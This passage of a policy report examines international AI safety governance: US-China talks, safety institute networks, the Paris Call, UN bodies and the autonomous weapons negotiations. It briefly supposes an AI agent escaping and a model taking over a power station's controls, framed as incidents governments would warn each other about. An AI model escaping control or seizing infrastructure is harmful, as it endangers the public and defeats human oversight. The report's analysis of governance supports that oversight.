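On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China catch up. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply in the two countries, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

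### The November round and the G20

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Bessent expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result or said publicly whether the meeting took place. It may have happened quietly, or officials may have postponed it.

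Trump and Xi will meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could discuss the guardrails, but trade is more urgent. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and in late November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). AsiaOne expects the Miami meeting to deal with the truce and with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. A published definition of an incident, or a list of contacts, would be a modest result but probably more useful than another statement of principle.

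### Exchange instead of negotiation

Most of the analysts who want these talks to succeed advise the governments not to bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings between technical specialists from both governments, who would share what they know about a short list of risks:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- errors by AI that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure

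The specialists would compare ways to test for these dangers before release and ways to reduce them. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what it learned. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-source models out of the talks, and they advise against seeking even shared norms. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. The leaders of the September round, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, had similar standing, but both work mainly on the economy.

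Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks of its own models for its own security, whatever the other does, and contact between them helps both do it better. The United States has more experience in frontier safety research, while China has run compulsory registration and testing of models for four years. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how China does this without copying the censorship.

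He admits that some safety techniques also make models more capable and suggests weighing one effect against the other. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure safety that precisely. He does not expect either side to accept the other's claims on trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, a long technical conversation should show whether they have thought seriously about it, though not whether they will act.

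Other analysts want the two countries to agree to more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would have the two governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite both ideas but consider them premature.

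Kimmel tried to find out which topics the United States and China could discuss productively despite the politics. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The six from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything. When he combined feasibility and value, the leading topics also included weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors. Thirteen people from one man's professional network can't settle much, but those who had negotiated with China were the more pessimistic group.

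These proposals are realistic about what the two governments would accept, but they weaken part of the case for a two-country start. If the talks involve no bargaining, it matters much less that two parties bargain more easily than 193. The advantage in secrecy and the chance to reduce each side's fear of the other remain, but these benefits are smaller than those of an agreement to set limits. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

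### Reasons to doubt a two-country start

The talks depend heavily on Xi and Trump themselves. Beijing appears to be counting on their rapport to get through disputes such as the one over American chip restrictions, according to Hindustan Times. Such rapport can disappear quickly, and political crises have halted earlier contacts. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. The AI dialogue is especially vulnerable because it is part of the trade consultations. Analysts want to keep export controls out of the dialogue, but a quarrel over tariffs could still end it.

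Support from both leaders may not be enough either. In September they agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported alongside the AI channel. In November, work on a memorandum to prevent accidents was still slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a crisis communications group still met in Washington at the start of that month, and a group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later in the month. The AI talks will have their best chance of surviving a change of leaders if the two countries can establish regular working meetings like these in time.

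Other countries would have no say in an agreement between the United States and China. The accident that best supports a hotline affected Australia, which would not be connected to it. Washington and Beijing could define an incident as something that threatens one of them and owe no warning to anyone else. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the exchange could grow into a wider network of specialists, but the two countries would by then have chosen the subjects and the vocabulary. This is a serious objection to making a two-country agreement the whole of AI safety cooperation, but a weaker objection to starting with one, because a model that either country made safer would be safer everywhere.

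Openly released models are a harder problem because users can change them without the developer's knowledge, making the original safeguards difficult to preserve. Almost all leading Chinese models are open, and the American government also encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint work on making them more secure but advise Washington not to press China to restrict them, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. That is probably good diplomatic advice, but it means not seeking limits on the models that both governments find hardest to control. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That is the right time to act on open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

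Trump has also said that he does not want to share technology. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The two governments could still exchange warnings, because a government can report that an agent has escaped without explaining how to build one. Trump's Treasury Secretary said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models in the November round, which would reveal more than warnings would.

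## The case for smaller groups of countries, or for dividing the work

Governments outside the talks between Washington and Beijing can act without waiting for those talks or for all 193 UN member states to agree. One view is that willing countries with the technical skill should act first and let others join later. Another is that several bodies should divide the work, with none in the lead. The UN would provide legitimacy and shared evidence, AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test advanced models) would do the testing, and the United States and China would manage crises.

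### Starting with the willing

A group that picks its own members can leave out governments that would block or weaken its decisions and favour countries with something to contribute. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation, and few governments have all three. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists safety institutes or similar bodies in just six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States) and the EU. Those seven could probably agree on a common test much sooner than a UN conference could, and other countries could adopt it once it worked.

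French president Emmanuel Macron urged the G7 in June 2026 to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has spoken of finding practical ways to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty requiring three audits for any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and the way the company is run. A network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Other proposals they reviewed put the lowest threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. The figure would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally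 capable models with less computation. Ten governments could agree on a new figure every few months, which would almost certainly be impossible for all 193 UN members.

The network could order a pause only where governments had given it authority, so without the United States and China it would stop very few frontier models. Its audits would also be limited because, according to Britain's institute, evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

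Countries without a leading developer could try to create one. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes, most of them European, proposed that countries pool computing power, data and skilled people (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). A coalition with its own frontier model could decide how carefully to build it, and would have something to bargain with. It would also add a competitor to a race that many supporters of cooperation already think is too fast.

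The G7's code of conduct for developers is a fair example of a small group admitting others later. Companies now use a framework supported by the OECD to report how they assess and reduce risks. A statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications welcomes much broader participation by companies and a growing number of developing countries in the associated "Friends Group". But the newcomers joined a process that seven rich countries had designed, and the companies report on themselves.

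### Summits that grew

The summits that began at Bletchley are the longest-running attempt to start with a small group of countries. Support grew from 28 states at the first summit, including the United States and China, to 58 signatories in Paris in February 2025 and 86 countries in New Delhi a year later. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

The number of countries tripled, but the promises about safety became weaker. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, governments and companies agreed that the Paris meeting would define risk thresholds, the levels of danger that would require international countermeasures. TVC News reports that Paris "went the other way". The statement there called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). An analysis carried by eTrade for all found that it shifted the summits' main focus away from long-term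 risks and gave more weight to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. The New Delhi summit produced only voluntary measures.

China signed the Paris declaration, the third in the series, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain had started the series, and a spokesperson for its prime minister said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal adequately with national security.

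Admitting more countries may be part of why the commitments weakened, but each host also chose its own agenda, and the government in Washington changed between Seoul and Paris. Four meetings are too few to separate these causes. They do suggest that a small group should settle the conditions of entry before it grows. Countries could sign in Paris without accepting the Seoul promise, and no one was responsible for checking whether governments had kept it.

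### The network of safety institutes

The safety institutes' network has been more practical. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that leaves out the word "safety". In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents.

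Joint tests matter because small changes in method can change a result. Scholefield and her colleagues note that rewording the prompts in an evaluation can significantly affect a model's score. If two institutes get different answers about the same model, running the test together is a good way to find out whether the model or the procedure is responsible.

But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so no company had to give foreign examiners access to an unreleased model for the exercise. The network also gained no authority to stop a release. China was not a founding member, which leaves a large gap in a body meant to compare the world's most capable models. Joint testing is still the clearest example of a small group doing technical work that the UN has no staff to do.

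### A treaty and a set of principles

The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI is the most demanding text any of these groups has produced. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. But it takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Ratification has been slower than signing.

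Parties to the convention must report to one another on how they apply it, which is more checking than any of the summit declarations provided for. But the convention is about human rights and exempts activities that protect national security, so a government could comply fully without testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) adds that the convention may put off states that see it as the product of a "closed shop" negotiation.

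In September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which the United States had drafted. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all members, including China and Russia, accepted the principles and that leaders are due to adopt them in December. It describes the principles as urging governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

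The published text is milder. Ministers "aim to" apply each sector's existing rules, limit new regulation to problems that current law cannot handle, and consider the downsides of delaying useful technology. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty", and any cooperation is voluntary. The principles don't mention AI by name, although the ministers' accompanying statement does.

Using existing regulators makes sense for much of AI. A medical regulator, for example, is better placed than a new AI agency to judge software that reads X-rays. It is less clear which regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model that can break into computers in any sector. A government that wanted compulsory tests for such models could argue that the principles allow it to fill this gap.

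The Carolina Principles won agreement from both the United States and China, which the other small groups have recently struggled to get. They did so by requiring almost nothing of developers. Nobody will check compliance, and it is hard to see what anyone would check for.

### The Paris Call

Macron tried again on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the updated list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Britain,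 Japan and Sierra Leone. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that those three took part in the meeting, which may explain why the Dutch list includes them.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three large American companies made promises to foreign governments that their own government did not make. This is an advantage of a mixed group over a meeting of states, because the companies control access to the models.

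The developers promised to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their models, and to keep the ability to shut them down, including during training and internal use. The developers and governments agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. On incident warnings, the signatories only recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

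The promise on outside testing is also weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could refuse an examiner and still claim to have kept its promise. The versions that governments published also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list it among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian text omits the word.

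Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The repository will be the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because they can see whether it contains comparable results.

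### Dividing the work

The second position is based on the fact that these tasks have different requirements. Scientific assessment benefits from experts of many nationalities, while a crisis call needs two people who can make decisions. Testing needs secrecy and access to the model. A body designed for one task will probably be bad at another. Natorski cites a survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals for international AI institutions into seven functions, from building scientific consensus to responding to emergencies. He also cites a proposal by Lewis Ho and colleagues for four separate bodies.

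Governments have come closest to endorsing such a division in the call for control over frontier AI that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), companies would carry out compulsory tests, while governments and regional bodies would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider whether to create an international agency to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a model crossed an agreed level of ability. The signatories were few but varied, and included leaders from Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Guterres welcomed the idea.

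Suppose an institute finds that a new model can take over the controls of a power station. It could warn the other institutes the same day, and they could repeat the test. The UN's Scientific Panel could later assess whether the problem affects models in general, which would help governments that have no testers. If an agent running on such a model got into a Chinese power station, the US government could use its channel to the Chinese government.

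The weakness of this plan is that nothing requires the different bodies to share information. No one has a duty to pass the institute's finding to the Panel, and institutes are least likely to publish their most alarming results. The United States and China don't have to tell the UN what they tell each other. Governments already divide the work, and this has the advantage that a failure in one forum doesn't stop the others. But to work as a plan, it would need rules about who informs whom, and how quickly.

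### Exclusion, overlap and the easiest forum

Leaving countries out can make them less safe as well as less influential. In June 2026, after the American order restricting access to Anthropic's models, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might restore access for chosen countries, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A country outside the scheme would run much of the same software as the partners but could not use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in it. There is good reason to keep such a model from attackers. Excluded countries would benefit if the partners shared their repairs promptly, but they would have to rely on the partners' goodwill.

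Overlap is a more ordinary problem. The Paris Call came seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian call, and both asked for common standards, independent evaluation and incident reports. At least four of the six countries that signed in Paris had signed the earlier call, though France had not. The companies' signatures justified the second text, which referred to the first and proposed using the institutes' network instead of creating another. Still, every new process takes time that officials could spend carrying out the last one, and small governments have few officials to spare.

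When forums multiply, governments and companies can also choose the least demanding. Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey accepted both the Carolina Principles and the call for compulsory testing in the same month. The two are compatible on a generous reading, but a government that later decides against compulsory tests can cite the G20. At the G7 in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum on AI guardrails. At Chapel Hill in September he supported a hands-off approach, and in November his company signed the Paris Call. These positions may all be sincere, since voluntary testing fits well enough with light regulation, but a signature in one forum is poor evidence of what a government or company will accept in another.

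A single UN forum would not solve this, because states could still turn to other forums. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, so even within the same forum, the proposals may be quite different a year later.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of all these approaches could agree that governments should share tests and warnings. They disagree about where to begin because they give different answers to six questions:

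- Will the United States and China consent? People who favour a two-country start think little can happen without them. Supporters of the UN and of small groups hope that others can build something the two will later join.
- How fast can each forum act? A small group can change a test in weeks, but a rule that few countries accept may have to go through the same negotiations again when others join.
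- What did the UN achieve with earlier dangerous technologies? Its supporters cite nuclear inspections, and its critics cite the failure to agree on checks for biological weapons.
- Whose scientific judgement will governments trust? The UN's Panel has the wider membership, while the institutes have handled the models themselves.
- Do meetings of all countries lead to working safety measures, or mainly to declarations? The summits' record makes this a fair question to ask of smaller meetings too.
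- Who has the money, the technical staff and the power to inspect? A forum without them depends on governments and companies that do, whatever its mandate.

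## Whether Washington and Beijing accept a UN role

The most common doubt about the UN is that it cannot win the cooperation of the two governments whose companies build frontier models. The United States openly opposes any UN role in governing AI. China has supported one for years but has had to give up little to do so. How much either position matters depends on what the UN is trying to do, because a government that would never admit an inspector may still tolerate a scientific report.

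### From sponsor to opponent

The United States proposed the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, under Joe Biden, and backed China's resolution on capacity-building that July. In August 2025, seven months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. His government let that resolution pass without a vote, though it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, the United States was the only member to oppose a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

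A month later Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the opposition explicit when he told the Security Council that Americans "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as Klare reported. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might not join any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States had requested the recorded vote, although the Assembly filled two other posts that day without a vote, including one with an American. Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The other 72 member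 states cast no vote, which may mean only that they were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid dues. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

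Eight days later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, signed this one, as did China. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the statement "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that AI companies approved of it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

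Since then Washington has continued to take a limited part in the UN's work on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part in the first Global Dialogue only at working level. A senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Ten days earlier, the State Department had held a summit in Washington, where 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI.

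On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its bad elements very carefully. The UN still expected a senior American diplomat at the Bridgetown summit four days later, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

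### Washington's reasons

Kratsios made the fullest American case in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He thinks nuclear power could have brought abundance if people had not abandoned it for decades, and he fears the same could happen with AI. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue keeps up "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, policy based on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

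Trump's more direct worry is that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). This is a strong objection to any agreement that nobody can check, because Washington would not know whether Chinese companies were complying. It would be much weaker against an agreement with reliable inspection, but the UN has no means of inspecting anyone's AI today. Kratsios's point about established companies is less convincing for frontier models. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs, like the treaty Scholefield and her colleagues propose, would not affect most small developers.

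When the American delegate asked for the vote in February, she gave sovereignty as her first reason. Kratsios argues that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ from place to place. He defines sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology, and he wants other countries to get it from American companies. "They build it; it's yours," he said of their data centres. He also announced new financing programmes and a corps of volunteers to help developing countries install American systems. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes this as an effort to set standards in practice by spreading American technology instead of negotiating.

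But the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and its co-chairs declined to make recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, such as the framework convention Singapore has suggested. Relying on American suppliers also limits a country's sovereignty, as the American order that cut off Anthropic's most capable model showed.

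The remaining fear is about who would be in charge. Kratsios warned that officials acting in the name of safety could raise the chance that somebody uses AI for "tyrannical control". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. The concern about China has some basis, because China does want to write the rules, but it would probably have more room to do so if the United States stayed away.

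None of these reasons rules out agreements between governments. Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi Jinping and attacked "globalist" regulation on the same trip. The United States might therefore agree with China on a limit on AI but refuse to let a UN body supervise the limit.

### China's initiatives

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Its principles include respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). An action plan followed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It calls for a "UN-centered" system and for governments to carry out the Global Digital Compact, according to *Proactive smart watch*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily. The commentary also concedes that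 chronic structural problems and rivalry between major powers hold the UN back.

At that conference Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn at a summit in South Korea that Trump skipped, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the first Global Dialogue ended. Eight more soon joined. The 37 countries include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the EU.

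WAICO is independent of the UN, though *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, its second is matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and its third is supporting the UN. Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks newcomers like WAICO are trying to take over a role that the UN should have filled. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

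Chinese diplomats still call the UN the main channel. China's ambassador in Geneva did so at the Global Dialogue and added that countries have a right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to EIN Presswire's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). In September, after China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should be central, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

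This position is popular at the UN. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In February, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which many of the 193 members also want. China's support for the UN may be sincere, but it also earns goodwill from countries that might buy Chinese models.

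### What China has accepted

China does not appear to have accepted a UN limit on its own models or let outsiders examine them, and either would be a better test of its support. The Assembly's resolutions, the Compact and the New Delhi statement are not binding. In September 2026 Chinese authorities issued the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That framework and the compulsory registration and testing of Chinese models are national measures, which Beijing can change when it likes.

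WAICO's founding agreement does not go much further. It covers only civilian AI, and the functions Magliveras lists include aligning rules and technical standards but not inspections. WAICO's council tries to reach consensus but, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. China has no veto, so the other members could in principle outvote it on a rule for frontier models. They seem unlikely to try, since most of them have little AI capability and WAICO's first promise is to help them get it. A member can also leave on a year's notice.

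The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 was more demanding because its proposed agency could verify compliance, and China did not sign it. The same month, China accepted the much milder Carolina Principles. Kratsios announced China's signature to reporters but gave them no copy of the text, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. These choices suggest but do not show that China objects to verification, since it may have had other reasons for not signing the Finnish and Norwegian call, such as a dislike of groups that choose their own members.

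Chinese officials often say that AI must remain under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. If so, Beijing could keep the promise entirely through its own officials, and foreigners could not check whether it had. The government can restrict its companies. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models.

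As long as Washington refuses international oversight, Beijing could offer to accept inspections if the United States did too, with little risk of having to allow them. China does not seem to have made that offer, which is a reason to doubt that it wants a UN body with real powers over frontier models. Still, China is less opposed to the UN than the United States is. It voted for the Panel and would probably vote to renew it.

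### How the veto affects proposals on AI

Washington and Beijing can each safely praise the Security Council, because each can veto any Council decision against its own developers. CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports that China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke in September 2025 of the Council's role in "advancing global AI governance".

The threat of a veto can also block a proposal, because sponsors have little reason to draft a text they expect to lose. Proposals for binding limits on frontier models are therefore likely to start outside the Council. The Council could still act on something all five permanent members wanted. Ma warned about terrorists using AI, and Bessent has said that the talks with China could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups. The Council could conceivably oblige every state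 to keep those capabilities from terrorists, which would put most of the new duties on other countries' governments.

The veto also affects the Panel indirectly. The United States lost the vote on the Panel's first members, but it can veto candidates for Secretary-General, and the next Secretary-General will propose the Panel's next members.

### Work that can go ahead without American consent

The Panel is the clearest example. It published its first report less than five months after the United States voted against appointing its members. Because the Panel relies on existing research, American companies can limit what it learns by publishing less, but they cannot stop it from writing reports. The United States can also slow this kind of work by cutting UN funding, even where its vote cannot block it.

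Technical standards don't need American consent either. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, specialists worked on common ways to test AI, and a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods of evaluating models. Such standards become powerful when governments require them. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. If enough of those users' governments barred models that had not passed a common test, American developers would have a good commercial reason to submit theirs for testing.

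This would be risky for the governments that tried it. Companies could withhold their best models, and Washington has shown it can cut off foreign users itself. Even the EU, which has a binding law and a large market, has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Countries would be safer acting together, and some are moving in that direction. By the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, up from about 20 countries in September. Another initiative, the Paris Call, had been endorsed by 17 states.

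The UN can also help countries deal with harm after a company has released a model. Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The framework Guterres proposed at Bridgetown is meant to help countries build this capacity, and Gill stressed that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. A trained response team would help a hospital in a poor country whatever Washington thought of the UN.

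Inspection would need American consent, because a majority in the General Assembly cannot force a laboratory in California to admit inspectors. An executive order of June 2026 invites American developers to give their own government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A government that will not require such access for its own officials is very unlikely to require it for the UN's. Companies could invite UN examiners, as PassBlue's essay proposed, but they would probably do so only if Washington had no objection. Binding limits on American training runs would also need American consent, and the UN has no more power over Chinese laboratories than over American ones.

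### What would settle the question

The next useful evidence of whether the United States accepts a UN role will come when the Assembly decides whether to continue the Global Dialogue, whose present mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. If the Americans let a renewal pass without a vote, they probably object to UN regulation but not to UN discussion. Allowing the American testing centre to share results with the Panel would be a stronger sign of acceptance, because the Panel cannot get those results from published research.

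China could show its intentions without waiting for anyone else by taking a step that put it at some disadvantage. It could invite examiners chosen by the UN to test an unreleased Chinese model and let them publish what they found, or it could let WAICO set a rule that restricted Chinese developers.

Doubts about the UN would prove largely right if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits with each other but refused to let any UN body check whether they were complying. If both governments instead agreed to report serious incidents to the UN under a shared definition, that would largely answer the doubts, even without inspections.

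American policy also depends on who is president. The United States went from sponsoring a resolution to voting against the Panel's members in less than two years, and its position could change back as quickly. The terms of the Panel's first members end on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next president takes office.

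## Whether UN negotiations keep pace: the talks on autonomous weapons

Even if the United States and China join a UN negotiation, it may move too slowly to matter. The best evidence about speed comes from the longest UN negotiation on a use of AI, the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks have produced a shared text but no binding rules, and in November 2026 the participants extended them by two years.

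Once a soldier has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. A soldier might send a drone to search a road for armoured vehicles and let its software choose which one to hit. The soldier may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

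The convention dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want another on autonomous weapons. But the convention's 128 parties decide by strict consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. They have adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

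### The first ten years

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on the subject, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT.

In August 2018, 88 states negotiated until 1.15 a.m. on what UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* calls the "unofficial sixth day" of a five-day meeting, and recommended only that they continue exploring options. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. According to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, one is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

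The group then failed to agree on a substantive report for the convention's review conference in December 2021 (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). That conference sent the matter back to the experts. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, warned that technology might overtake the discussions and regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

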